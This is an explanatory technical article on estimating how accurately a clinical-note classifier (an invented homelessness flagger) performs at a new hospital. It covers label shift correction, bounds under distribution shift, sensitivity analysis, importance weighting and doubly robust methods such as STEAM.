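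That is the same answer as the Rogan–Gladen formula gives, because this example used only two different scores. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the matrix method is roughly equivalent to EM with scores this coarse. EM does better with finer scores, and its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than the matrix method's in the paper's tests on synthetic data and images.

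Like the matrix method, EM needs an invertible matrix, but it also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of source notes with a score of 0.80 should be cases. Neural networks' scores are often miscalibrated until developers adjust them on held-out data, and Garg and colleagues cite experiments in which EM without this adjustment did worse than the matrix method. A prompted model that answers only yes or no produces no scores, so a hospital using one would have to rely on the matrix method.

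Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on three medical datasets. They trained small neural networks on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, then removed cases from the test data until the prevalence was 20%.

| Dataset | True prevalence | EM estimate | Matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

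EM was closer on two of the three. The researchers had changed only the prevalence, so the label shift assumption held by design, but the average estimates were still off by up to 5 points for EM and 11 for the matrix method. Part of the matrix method's error probably came from measuring the confusion matrix on the training data instead of a held-out test set.

*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives theoretical support for earlier findings that EM is robust. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes an estimator that consistently beat EM on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Neither result shows how well these methods work on clinical notes, where the main difficulty may be that the label shift assumption does not hold.

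### Milder cases and different referrals

The argument for assuming label shift in medicine is that diseases cause symptoms, and do so in the same way everywhere. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) states that "geography does not alter the impact of disease on the human body". That may be true of two patients who are equally ill, but patients at one hospital may be more severely ill than those at another.

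A test's accuracy can change when a disease is rarer or more common, which doctors call the spectrum effect. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. One reason is that hospitals with many cases often get them by referral, after another doctor has picked out the patients with clear signs of disease. Accuracy can also change when prevalence stays the same. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* uses invented cholesterol data to show that a test can look nearly perfect on a mix of very ill and very healthy people, and much worse on borderline patients, even if half of each group has the disease.

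The typical pattern is too unreliable to use as a correction. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests in patients before and after referral to a specialist. For the seven tests based on signs and symptoms, sensitivity was 0.03 to 0.30 higher before referral, the opposite of the expected spectrum effect. For ultrasound in sinusitis, it was 0.22 lower before referral. Many of these differences are imprecise, and the researchers found no pattern that applied to all tests.

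A more severe case is not always easier to classify from text. A patient who has lived on the street for years may have "homeless" in every note, while a clinician may write only that a newly homeless patient is staying with a cousin. But in the competition on notes from Boston and Washington, programs did worse on the complicated notes that patients with severe needs tended to have.

Even a modest spectrum effect would make the estimate for the invented hospital wrong. Suppose half of its cases have indirect wording, which lowers sensitivity to 0.79, and fewer of its other notes mention shelters, which raises specificity to 0.96. A flag rate of 6.7% would then imply a prevalence of 3.6% rather than 2%, and a PPV of 0.42 rather than 0.27.

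Verbal autopsies are a useful comparison for clinical text. In countries where many people die without seeing a doctor, interviewers ask relatives what symptoms the person had before dying, and a program assigns the cause of death. Most programs use the answers to a questionnaire, but *From Narratives to Numbers* (2024) uses only the relatives' free-text accounts. Researchers often train these programs on deaths in one population and use them to estimate how common each cause is in another, much as a hospital might use a classifier trained at another hospital.

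Assigning causes of death from reported symptoms raises similar problems. *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death* (2008) relies on label shift, assuming that a given cause produces the same reported symptoms in hospital deaths and in the community. It notes that the assumption is easier to satisfy for a few symptoms at a time than for all of them together. But *Bayesian Federated Cause-of-Death Classification and Quantification Under Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that populations usually describe systematically different symptoms for the same cause, because they differ in disease patterns, access to care and culture. *Regularized Bayesian transfer learning for population level etiological distributions* (2018) found large errors when programs trained on non-local deaths classified local ones.

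### Checking the assumption with scores

A flag rate can occasionally show that the source figures do not apply. In *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires*, researchers gave general-practice patients two questionnaires for a disorder involving distressing physical symptoms. The share of patients who tested positive was incompatible with one published pair of sensitivity and specificity values, which came from a setting where the disorder was common. Usually, though, a single flag rate cannot show whether the source figures apply. For the invented classifier, any rate from 5% to 90% fits some prevalence.

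The scores allow a stricter check. Suppose the source hospital divides them into three bands and the classifier flags notes in the top two.

| Score | Source cases | Source non-cases | Expected target notes at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 2.4% |
| Middle | 20% | 4% | 4.3% |
| Low | 10% | 95% | 93.3% |

If the target hospital had 1.0% of its notes in the high band and 5.7% in the middle band, its flag rate would still be 6.7%. But the share in the high band would imply a prevalence of zero, and the share in the middle band a prevalence of about 11%. No single prevalence fits both, so something other than prevalence must have changed.

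The label shift assumption can be false even when scores match the expected pattern, because cases described in words the classifier never learned, such as "undomiciled", can get scores similar to those of non-cases.

### When prevalence changes only for some patients

Prevalence may change differently in different groups of patients. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives an example in which a disease affects 20% of younger and 40% of older people at the source, but 10% and 50% at the target. If the two age groups are the same size, overall prevalence is 30% in both places. A method that estimates only overall prevalence would make no correction, even though the risk is higher for older patients and lower for younger ones at the target.

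The Conditional Probability Shift Model lets prevalence depend on a characteristic such as age or sex. If the characteristic is age, the model requires only that cases of the same age look alike at both hospitals, and that non-cases of the same age do too. This is a weaker condition than ordinary label shift. Ordinary EM calculates a single average prevalence in each round, while this model's version fits a regression of prevalence on the characteristic.

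The team tested it on intensive-care records from MIMIC, using laboratory results and other numerical data rather than notes. They selected patients so that 5% of each age group had a given disease at the "source", while at the "target" 5% of patients under 60 and 75% of older patients had it. The table gives balanced accuracy for logistic regression, a simple classifier. SEES is an earlier method that also allows for changes within groups.

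| Disease | No correction | EM | SEES | Conditional Probability Shift Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Diabetes | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Kidney disease | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Fluid disorders | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The new model did best in all four cases, but the shift was extreme. If the two age groups were the same size, a rule that predicted disease in everyone over 60 would have had a balanced accuracy of about 0.86, better than the model achieved for three of the four diseases. In other settings, SEES did better than the new model, usually when the source prevalence was 20%, and slightly when the classifier was a neural network. The researchers also created the shift themselves, in a way that ensured the model's main condition was met. They leave open how to choose the right characteristic and how much harm a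 small violation of that condition would do.

A hospital can apply the same idea more simply by using the Rogan–Gladen formula separately for each group. Suppose 10,000 of the invented target hospital's notes come from its emergency department and 40,000 from its clinics, with flag rates of 10.1% and 5.85%. The estimated prevalences are 6% and 1%, which give the same total of 1,000 cases as before. But the PPV is 0.53 in the emergency department and 0.15 in the clinics, so social workers with limited time should start with the emergency flags. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both departments. That may not hold, since the epilepsy models at the University of Pennsylvania lost accuracy between departments, so a hospital should check it, ideally with source figures for each type of department.

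## Can accuracy be known without labels, and how wide is the uncertainty?

The prevalence correction gives the target hospital a PPV without local labels, but only if clinicians write up cases the same way at both hospitals. Other methods that use no target labels also depend on an assumption, and *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that they must. Even an analyst who knows everything about the source notes and their labels, and everything about the target notes except their labels, can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at the target only if an assumption about how the hospitals differ narrows the possible labelling rules there to one. A labelling rule is the chance that a note with given content is a true case, and it depends on patients' real circumstances as well as on the hospital's definition.

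### Identical notes, different labels

Two hypothetical target hospitals, North and South, have 50,000 notes each, identical word for word. The invented classifier flags the same 3,350 notes at each, and 900 of those flags are correct at both. A thousand of the unflagged notes contain the phrase "staying with his cousin for now". At North, these patients have homes and are recovering from surgery with relatives, but at South they have lost their homes.

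| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged notes | 3,350 | 3,350 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 1,100 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy | 0.949 | 0.929 |

Any method that uses only the source data and the unlabelled target notes has the same input for North and South. It must therefore give both the same accuracy estimate, which is wrong for at least one of them. Labelling more source notes would not help, because it would show only what the phrase usually means at the source.

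The general proof works the same way. Suppose two labelling rules both fit the available data but differ on some of the target notes. Take a classifier that flags a disputed note only if the second rule gives it a higher chance of being a case than the first rule does. On every disputed note, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under the first rule than under the second, so it has two possible accuracies. If only one rule fits the data, the analyst can calculate the chance of an error on each target note and take the average.

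This result may not hold for a particular classifier. For example, accuracy would stay the same if 50 correct flags became false alarms and 50 false alarms became correct flags. A method can also estimate accuracy well at many hospitals if its assumption roughly holds at each of them.

Covariate shift and label shift each leave only one possible rule, but the two rules differ. Garg and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the two assumptions always lead to different error rates from the same data. The invented hospital, where the classifier flags 6.7% of notes, shows how large the difference can be. In the covariate shift row, the only assumed change in the mix of notes is the share that the classifier flags.

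| Assumption | Prevalence | PPV | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 2.0% | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.949 |
| Covariate shift | 7.9% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.964 |

The hospital has about 1,000 notes about homeless patients under one assumption and 3,900 under the other, and the flag rate gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

Covariate shift is also a weaker assumption than it sounds. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) describes points on a line that alternate between the source, where every label is 0, and the target, where every label is 1. No point occurs in both, so no point has changed its label and covariate shift holds. Yet a classifier that is perfect at the source is wrong on nearly every target point, however closely the points are packed.

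Clinical notes raise the same problem, because the same note rarely appears word for word at two hospitals. The assumption is meaningful only after an analyst sorts notes into kinds, such as notes that mention a shelter or notes about staying with friends, and assumes that notes of each kind have the same chance of being cases at both hospitals.

### From an assumption to a range

An analyst who doubts that these chances are equal can assume that they are close. A target note is matched if its kind also occurs at the source, and d is the largest plausible average change in the chance that a matched note is a case. The probability that the classifier is right equals that chance for a flagged note and one minus that chance for an unflagged note. If the chance moves from 0.80 to 0.75, the probability of a right answer therefore falls by 0.05 for a flagged note and rises by 0.05 for an unflagged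 one. Averaged over all matched notes, accuracy changes by at most d.

The source labels contain no information about notes in the support gap, so the classifier may be right on all of them or wrong on all of them. Let g be the support gap and A the accuracy on matched notes if the labelling rule had not changed, which an analyst can estimate by reweighting the source labels. Then:

lowest accuracy = (1 − g) × (A − d)

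highest accuracy = (1 − g) × (A + d) + g

If A is 0.93, d is 0.03 and the support gap is 8%, the lowest possible accuracy is 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.83 and the highest is 0.92 × 0.96 + 0.08 = 0.96. Without a further assumption, the data cannot rule out either end, and collecting more unlabelled notes would not narrow the range. The range also leaves out sampling error. If A were uncertain by 0.02 in each direction, the range would grow to 0.81–0.98.

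The gap contributes more than half of the original width, so it is worth reading some of the notes in it. If most are eye-test forms with no mention of housing, the hospital can reasonably assume that the classifier is right to leave them unflagged, and a clinician can judge whether that assumption holds.

The size of the gap also depends on how the analyst sorts the notes. If "undomiciled" is its own kind, every note with that word falls in the gap. Putting these notes in a broad kind called "housing problem" shrinks the gap, but the chance of being a case may then differ more between hospitals, so d should be larger. An analyst who reports a small gap and a small d for very broad kinds of note has probably made the range too narrow.

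### Why the range says little about a rare condition

An accuracy range of 0.83 to 0.96 is of limited use to the hospital, because a program that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.98 at a prevalence of 2%. The hospital needs to know how many homeless patients the classifier misses, and that number can change greatly with a tiny change in the proportion of cases among the unflagged notes. The invented target hospital has 46,650 unflagged notes. If the PPV is 0.27, about 900 flags are correct, and sensitivity then depends on how many cases are among the unflagged notes.

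| Share of unflagged notes that are cases | Missed cases | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| 0.2% | 93 | 0.91 | 0.949 |
| 0.5% | 233 | 0.79 | 0.946 |
| 1% | 467 | 0.66 | 0.942 |
| 2% | 933 | 0.49 | 0.932 |

When the share of unflagged notes that are missed cases rises from 0.2% to 1%, accuracy falls by less than 0.01, but sensitivity falls from 0.91 to 0.66. A value of d that looks strict for accuracy can therefore allow any sensitivity from 0 to 1. With d at 0.03, the chance of being a case could change enough to affect 1,500 of 50,000 notes. That is more than the 900 correct flags, so every flag could be a false alarm, which would make sensitivity 0. The 93 missed cases could instead all be non-cases, which would make sensitivity 1.

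A hospital that cares about sensitivity should therefore set separate limits for flagged and unflagged notes. To guarantee a sensitivity of at least 0.80 with 900 correct flags, it would have to be sure that at most 225 of the unflagged notes (0.48%) are cases.

### Bounds from learning theory

Computer scientists have tried to put an upper limit on the error at a new site using quantities they can measure. The best-known attempt comes from domain adaptation, the study of how to train a classifier on one kind of data for use on another. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) begin with a bound that adds the source error, the distance between the two sets of inputs, and the average difference between the two labelling rules. They expect the last term, which is close in meaning to d, to be small in practice, but the narrower definition of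 homelessness would change the labels of 40 of the 1,000 invented source notes, a difference of 0.04.

Their main bound avoids comparing the labelling rules directly. It covers every classifier in a chosen family, such as all those that add up weighted word counts:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

The divergence is the largest difference between the hospitals in how often any two classifiers from the family disagree. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, source plus target, that a single classifier from the family could achieve. The proof compares the hospital's classifier with that ideal one:

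1. The target error of the hospital's classifier is at most the ideal classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target notes.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source notes plus the divergence.
3. Their rate of disagreement on source notes is at most the sum of their source errors.

The bound is the sum of these terms. An analyst can estimate the divergence from unlabelled notes, but λ includes an error at the target hospital. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires at least some target labels. A hospital without labels has to assume that λ is small, meaning that one classifier could work well at both hospitals.

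The bound is also usually too loose to be useful. Suppose every source note has a letterhead that no target note has. One classifier in the family flags every note, and another flags only notes with that letterhead. They agree on every source note and disagree on every target note, so the divergence is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. The letterhead is irrelevant to homelessness, but it still loosens the bound because the divergence is computed from the two classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most between source and target.

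The formula above leaves out sampling error, and allowing for it raises the error limit. With 50,000 unlabelled notes from each hospital and a family that uses only ten features of the text, the allowance adds 0.29 to the limit at 95% confidence. With 1,000 features, a modest vocabulary, it adds 2.7, although no error rate can exceed 1.

### Training a second classifier to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get a tighter bound by considering only the classifier that the hospital plans to use. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first one on source data and disagree with it as often as possible on target data. If even a determined critic finds little to disagree about, the first classifier's error has probably not grown much. Apart from sampling error, the bound is:

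target error ≤ source error + (disagreement at target − disagreement at source)

Suppose a critic disagrees with the invented classifier on 2% of source notes and 12% of target notes. Adding that difference of 0.10 to the source error of 0.06 gives a target error of at most 0.16. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence adds another 0.08, nearly all of it because the source hospital labelled only 1,000 notes. Accuracy at the target would then be at least 0.76.

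The bound holds if the true labels differ from the classifier's answers no more than the critic does, by the same measure. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because nobody chose the true labels to make the classifier fail, whereas the critic is designed to find disagreements. But they point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. Anyone using the method must therefore judge whether a simple critic can differ from the classifier at least as much as the true labels do.

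They tested this on 11 sets of images, including satellite photographs and medical slides. The table leaves out models trained to make source and target data look alike, which tend to violate the assumption.

| Method | How often true accuracy was at least as high as predicted | Average distance from true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier methods | 12–30% | 0.07–0.11 |
| Critic using all the model's internal features | 100% | 0.28 |
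| Critic using only the model's output scores | 99% | 0.15 |
| The same, without the allowance for sampling error | 76% | 0.08 |

The earlier methods, including average thresholded confidence from the same paper as the impossibility result, are designed to give a close estimate of accuracy rather than a safe lower limit. Their estimates were closer on average but usually too high, and by more when the true accuracy was low. The critic's more cautious figure is therefore the better guide for a hospital that wants to avoid a bad classifier.

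For models trained to make source and target data look alike, the critic's bound based on output scores held only 75% of the time. Such training hides the differences that the critic uses. A hospital should therefore not rely on this bound for a model like Zhang and Li's, which hides where a record came from.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tried to tighten the bound further. The critic is trained to agree with the model on source examples and disagree with it on target examples, and these aims conflict when target examples closely resemble source examples. *ODD* reduces the reward for disagreeing on such examples. In a text test, a model labelled online comments as toxic or not, and only the target comments mentioned Black people. The model's accuracy was about 75% at the source and 65% at the target. The original method gave a lower limit of 58% for target accuracy, and *ODD* gave 63%.

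Both limits were correct, and the new one was close enough to be useful. But the researchers had balanced the data so that half of the comments were toxic, which makes the task very different from finding the 2% of notes that concern homeless patients. The tighter limits also held slightly less often across the benchmark tests, 93% of the time when the critic used output scores, compared with 99% for the original method.

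The new version has another weakness for clinical notes because it assumes that, on similar examples, the classifier makes no more errors at the target than at the source. If the target hospital defines homelessness differently, new errors will appear on notes that resemble those from the source.

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of labelling difference is undefined when there is a support gap, because the source has no labelling rule for notes that never occur there. They instead compare each target example with similar source examples. Their bound followed the true error well across 179 enzyme families, but calculating it requires target labels.

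Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, used hospital records to study a case in which doctors' decisions, for example about whom to test, determine which source patients have labels. Correcting for both this selection and covariate shift gave more accurate estimates of the target error than correcting for either alone. The result is still a single estimate that depends on two assumptions the data cannot test, so a hospital would need to put a range around it.

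### Changing the odds

A sensitivity analysis provides such a range by recalculating the estimate under increasingly strong violations of an assumption. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, start from covariate shift and then multiply every patient's odds of the outcome by the same factor. A factor of 1 keeps the covariate shift assumption, and a factor of 0.5 gives each patient at the target half the odds of a similar patient at the source. The right factor can't be determined from the data, but each factor implies a certain prevalence, which a hospital may know roughly from other sources.

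The researchers applied the method to a model that predicts death within ten years among heart surgery patients. The source patients had declined to join a randomised trial that the target patients joined. About 18.6% of the source patients died, so they considered target death rates from half to double that figure. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Giving everyone a 50% chance of dying would score 0.25, so the model could be useful or could do worse than that constant guess.

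The same method gives the following results for the invented homelessness classifier at a flag rate of 6.7%. The calculation again uses only whether each note was flagged.

| Assumed prevalence | Factor on the odds | PPV | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.941 |
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.949 |
| 4% | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.962 |
| 7.9% | 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.964 |

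The 2% row matches the label shift estimate, and the 7.9% row corresponds to covariate shift. A hospital confident that prevalence is between 1% and 4%, perhaps from a city count of homeless people, could conclude that sensitivity is between 0.86 and 0.91.

This range is far narrower than the one from d because multiplying all the odds by one factor is a much stronger assumption. Under it, the chance of being a case cannot rise for notes with the word "undomiciled" while falling for the rest. The table would be badly wrong for South, where a thousand unflagged notes concern homeless patients, prevalence is 4% and sensitivity is 0.45. The PPV column is more useful because it shows how much the hospital could gain from a better estimate of prevalence.

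### How to choose d

The most objective way to choose d is to use labels from several earlier hospitals. Suppose the source hospital has compared its labelling rule with those of five others and found average differences between 0.01 and 0.05. If the target is no more unusual than those five, there is a one-in-six chance that its difference exceeds the largest of them, so 0.05 would be a fairly cautious choice. With small samples, chance alone makes two labelling rules look different, which would make d too large.

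*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives formal methods for applying results from several studies to a new population. Analysts can test whether the earlier studies agree because all of them have labels. For the new population, they must either choose the size of the shift in advance or derive it from a known prevalence. Few hospitals will have labels from enough earlier sites to set the size of the shift this way.

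A hospital can also ask its own experts. In their paper on impossibility theorems, Ben-David and colleagues recommend assumptions that an expert in the field could judge for a particular task. Clinicians can say which kinds of note their hospital would label differently, though few could put a number on the average change in a probability. Suppose 4% of the target's notes describe patients staying with friends, and the experts think the chance of being a case has changed by 0.5 for these. Another 1% mention a motel, and the local definition reverses the label for all of them. Then d is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.03. This estimate depends on the experts having thought of every kind of note that matters. The target's reviewers could check it by relabeling some source notes.

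Experts may also disagree. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019), which concerns the effects of treatments, recommends trying a range of possible assumption violations because the data cannot identify the right one. It leaves the use of expert knowledge in choosing that range to future research.

The third approach works backwards from the decision. Steingrimsson and colleagues describe their method as a way to find how large a violation must be to change the conclusion. If accuracy on matched notes is 0.93 and the support gap is 8%, a hospital that requires an accuracy of at least 0.80 could accept a d of up to 0.06. If it requires 0.85, the limit drops to 0.006, and a few borderline notes could be enough to exceed it.

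The data cannot determine d, so an analyst who wants to approve a classifier can simply choose a small value. But a hospital that relies on a single estimate under covariate shift is also choosing a value, because it assumes that d and the support gap are both zero, usually without evidence. Fixing d before calculating the range makes it harder to choose a convenient value. Reporting the d at which the decision would change is better still, because readers who disagree about the likely size of d can all use the result.

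Someone still has to judge whether the true change is likely to be smaller than that limit. For accuracy, expert judgement and relabelled source notes can be enough to distinguish a d of 0.02 from one of 0.10. But if 0.2% of unflagged notes would be cases under the source's labelling rule, an increase of only 0.3 percentage points in that share would push the invented classifier's sensitivity below 0.80. No expert could rule out such a small increase, so the hospital would have to label some of its own unflagged notes.

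## Can the source labels be reweighted to represent the new hospital?

Suppose two hospitals differ only in their mix of notes, and every kind of note at the target hospital also occurs at the source. The source labels are then enough to estimate accuracy at the target, as long as we weight each kind of note to match its share there, a method called importance weighting. Pollsters do something similar when they have interviewed too few young people and give each young person's answer extra weight.

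The analyst first trains a site model to tell the two hospitals' notes apart, then converts its probabilities into density ratios. If p is the predicted probability that a note came from the target hospital, then:

density ratio = p / (1 − p) × (number of source notes / number of target notes)

The last factor corrects for the different numbers of notes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 invented source notes and 3,000 of the 50,000 target notes record that the patient is staying with friends or relatives. A good site model would give these notes a p of 3,000 / 3,100 = 0.968, or odds of 30 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 1,000 / 50,000 gives a density ratio of 0.6, which is correct because such notes make up 6% of the target notes and 10% of the source notes.

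Finally, the analyst averages the classifier's errors on the labelled source notes, weighting each error by its note's density ratio. The table divides the source notes into three kinds.

| Kind of note | Source notes | Cases | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Share of target notes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words such as "homeless" | 200 | 160 | 156 | 30 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Staying with friends or relatives | 100 | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6% | 0.60 |
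| No sign of a housing problem | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89% | 1.27 |

The classifier makes 34 errors on the first kind of note and 26 on the second. The weighted error is (0.25 × 34 + 0.60 × 26) / 1,000 = 0.024, compared with 0.060 at the source. Sensitivity is the weighted number of correct flags divided by the weighted number of cases:

(0.25 × 156 + 0.60 × 24) / (0.25 × 160 + 0.60 × 40) = 53.4 / 64 = 0.83

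The earlier covariate shift estimate for this hospital was 0.70. It divided the notes only into flagged and unflagged, and so assumed that cases were as common among the target's unflagged notes as among the source's. Dividing the notes into three kinds shows that most of the target's extra unflagged notes contain no sign of a housing problem. Both estimates assume covariate shift and fit the flag rate of 6.7%, but they differ because one uses two kinds of note and the other uses three.

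Both would be wrong if the labelling rule had changed, which no set of weights can repair.

### What the weighted labels are worth

Weighting makes an estimate less precise when a few labels count for much more than the rest. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

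Suppose an analyst has 200 labels, 20 with a weight of 10 and 180 with a weight of 1. The weights add up to 380 and their squares to 2,180, so the effective sample size is 380² / 2,180, or about 66. If all 200 labels are cases and the estimated sensitivity is 0.90, weighting widens the 95% interval from ±0.04 to about ±0.07.

Each measure has its own effective sample size. Sensitivity is calculated only from cases, and in the three-kind example the 200 source cases have an effective sample size of about 168. Reweighting for that shift loses little precision because the target has fewer of both kinds of case, so neither kind gets a very large weight.

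The estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is high, because the formula does not account for errors in the weights or for a support gap.

### Adding a second model

An alternative to weighting is imputation, in which an analyst trains a model on the source labels to predict the missing target labels. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Augmented Model Accuracy Transfer Inference with High Dimensional Features*, explain that weighting requires correct density ratios and imputation requires a correct prediction model. A doubly robust method combines the two approaches and works if either the density ratios or the prediction model is correct.

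For the error rate, let m be a model's predicted chance that the classifier is wrong about a given note. One doubly robust estimate is:

target error = average of m over the target notes + weighted average of (actual error − m) over the source notes

Suppose m is 10% for notes with plain words and 20% for notes about staying with friends, but the classifier is wrong on 17% and 26% of them. The first term is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.017, which is too low. The second term adds 0.05 × 0.07 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.007, which raises the estimate to the correct value, 0.024. If m had been right and the weights wrong, the second term would have averaged zero and the estimate would still have been right. If both m and the weights are wrong, the estimate can be wrong.

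### How STEAM works

Wang and colleagues showed that source accuracy figures are inconsistent under covariate shift and developed STEAM, a doubly robust method for clinical records. It starts with the classifier, which gives each record a score for the disease, and a site model trained on the unlabelled records of both populations.

1. **Calibrated weights.** STEAM does not take the site model's probabilities at face value. It looks at records that have similar scores from both models and calculates what share of them came from the source. That share gives the density ratio.
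2. **The chance of being a case at each score.** STEAM takes the source labels at and around each score and averages them with those weights. The result is a smooth curve of the chance that a target record with a given score is a case.
3. **Projection onto the target.** STEAM reads a probability off the curve for every unlabelled target record. Sensitivity is the sum of the probabilities above the threshold divided by the sum of all of them. If they add up to 2,670 for the flagged notes and 530 for the rest, sensitivity is 2,670 / 3,200 = 0.83. PPV, specificity and AUC come from similar sums.

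The second step is necessary because, even under covariate shift, notes with the same score can have a different chance of being cases at the two hospitals. Suppose half of the source notes with a score of 0.50 mention a motel, and 80% of those are cases. The other half mention a past stay in a shelter, and 20% of those are cases. Overall, 50% of the source notes with that score are cases. If three quarters of the target notes with that score mention a motel and the rest mention a past shelter stay, 65% of them are cases.

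STEAM's estimates approach the right value as the data grow if either the site model or the disease model is correctly specified. A correct site model gives the right weights. If the disease model is correct instead, its score contains everything in the record that bears on the diagnosis, so records with the same score have the same chance of being cases in both populations. The estimates then still approach the right value even if the weights in the second step are wrong.

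STEAM uses cross-validation to avoid overestimating accuracy, because the same labels train and test the classifier. It computes confidence intervals by repeating the calculation many times, randomly varying how much each label counts.

### What the simulations found

Wang and colleagues tested STEAM on about 10,000 simulated records, each with ten features, using 200 or 400 source labels. The table shows results for 200 labels, a moderate shift and a site model that wrongly left out an interaction between two features. The threshold gave a false alarm rate of 5%. Bias is the average error, and typical error is the root mean square error, which also includes random variation.

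| Method | PPV: bias | PPV: typical error | Sensitivity: bias | Sensitivity: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source figure, uncorrected | +0.037 | 0.053 | +0.036 | 0.099 |
| 100 target labels | +0.002 | 0.058 | +0.004 | 0.105 |
| Plain weighting | +0.020 | 0.045 | +0.019 | 0.090 |
| Earlier doubly robust method | −0.008 | 0.046 | +0.008 | 0.089 |
| STEAM | 0.000 | 0.039 | +0.007 | 0.076 |

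Plain weighting removed only about half of the bias, and STEAM removed most of it. For AUC, however, STEAM barely reduced the typical error, from 0.038 for the uncorrected source figure to 0.037.

In the simulations, a hospital would need about 120 to 200 target labels to match STEAM with 200 source labels under a weak or moderate shift. Under a strong shift it would need about 100 to 150, because more of STEAM's weight fell on fewer source records.

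These results are probably better than a hospital should expect for homelessness. The simulation was designed so that covariate shift held. About 45% of its records were also cases, so 200 labels included about 90 cases. At the invented source hospital, 200 random notes would include only about 40 cases, so the estimate of sensitivity would be much less precise.

### The rheumatoid arthritis test

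Wang and colleagues also applied STEAM to a classifier for rheumatoid arthritis at Partners HealthCare, the Boston system now called Mass General Brigham. The source was the system's 2009 data on 20,451 patients. A rheumatologist had labelled 267 of them by reading their charts. The targets were later versions of the same database, from 25,405 patients in 2011 to 39,550 in 2017. Reviewers had labelled 100 to 200 patients in each target year, but the team used those labels only to check the estimates.

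The AUC had fallen by 2015 and 2017, so the 2009 figure was too high for those years. Patients' ages had changed, the system had switched to Epic's record software, and diagnosis codes had moved to a new version. STEAM's estimates stayed close to those from the later labels. For sensitivity, PPV and negative predictive value, they were also 3.1 to 5.8 times as efficient, meaning reviewers would have had to label roughly 3 to 6 times as many patients to get equally precise figures by chart review.

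That comparison measures only precision, because nobody knows the classifier's true accuracy in those years. A small bias would also have gone undetected with the later labels, because in the simulations an AUC measured on 100 target labels was typically off by about 0.05.

The test also differs a lot from moving a text classifier to a new hospital. It followed one health system over time, and its classifier used 21 features instead of raw notes. These included counts of diagnosis codes, prescriptions, laboratory results, and diseases and drugs that a program had extracted from the notes. Two hospitals' notes are likely to differ in far more ways than two versions of such a list.

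STEAM is not designed for cases where features far outnumber labels, but Zhou and colleagues' method, DRAMATIC, can handle them. It evaluates a model with a few predictors and uses many other features, which can include terms extracted from notes, to describe how the populations differ. It is doubly robust only if few of those features matter, an assumption called sparsity. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a genetic risk model for diabetes in two groups of patients at Mass General Brigham, so it also has not been tested on raw notes from a second hospital.

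### When only some patients could get a label

STEAM assumes that the source hospital chose patients for labelling at random, which is often untrue. For example, most of the University of Washington's training notes were not chosen at random, and some outcomes are known only for patients whose doctor ordered a test.

The method that Ulichney and Coston published in June 2026 corrects for both this selection and covariate shift. In its simplest form, each labelled source record's weight is its density ratio divided by the chance that such a record was labelled. If notes about staying with friends have a density ratio of 0.6 and reviewers labelled one in four of them, each labelled note gets a weight of 2.4. The full method adds a model of the classifier's expected error, much like the doubly robust estimate above, so that modest mistakes in the weights have less effect on the accuracy estimate.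 A source hospital that used a known rule to choose which notes to label can calculate the chance of labelling instead of estimating it.

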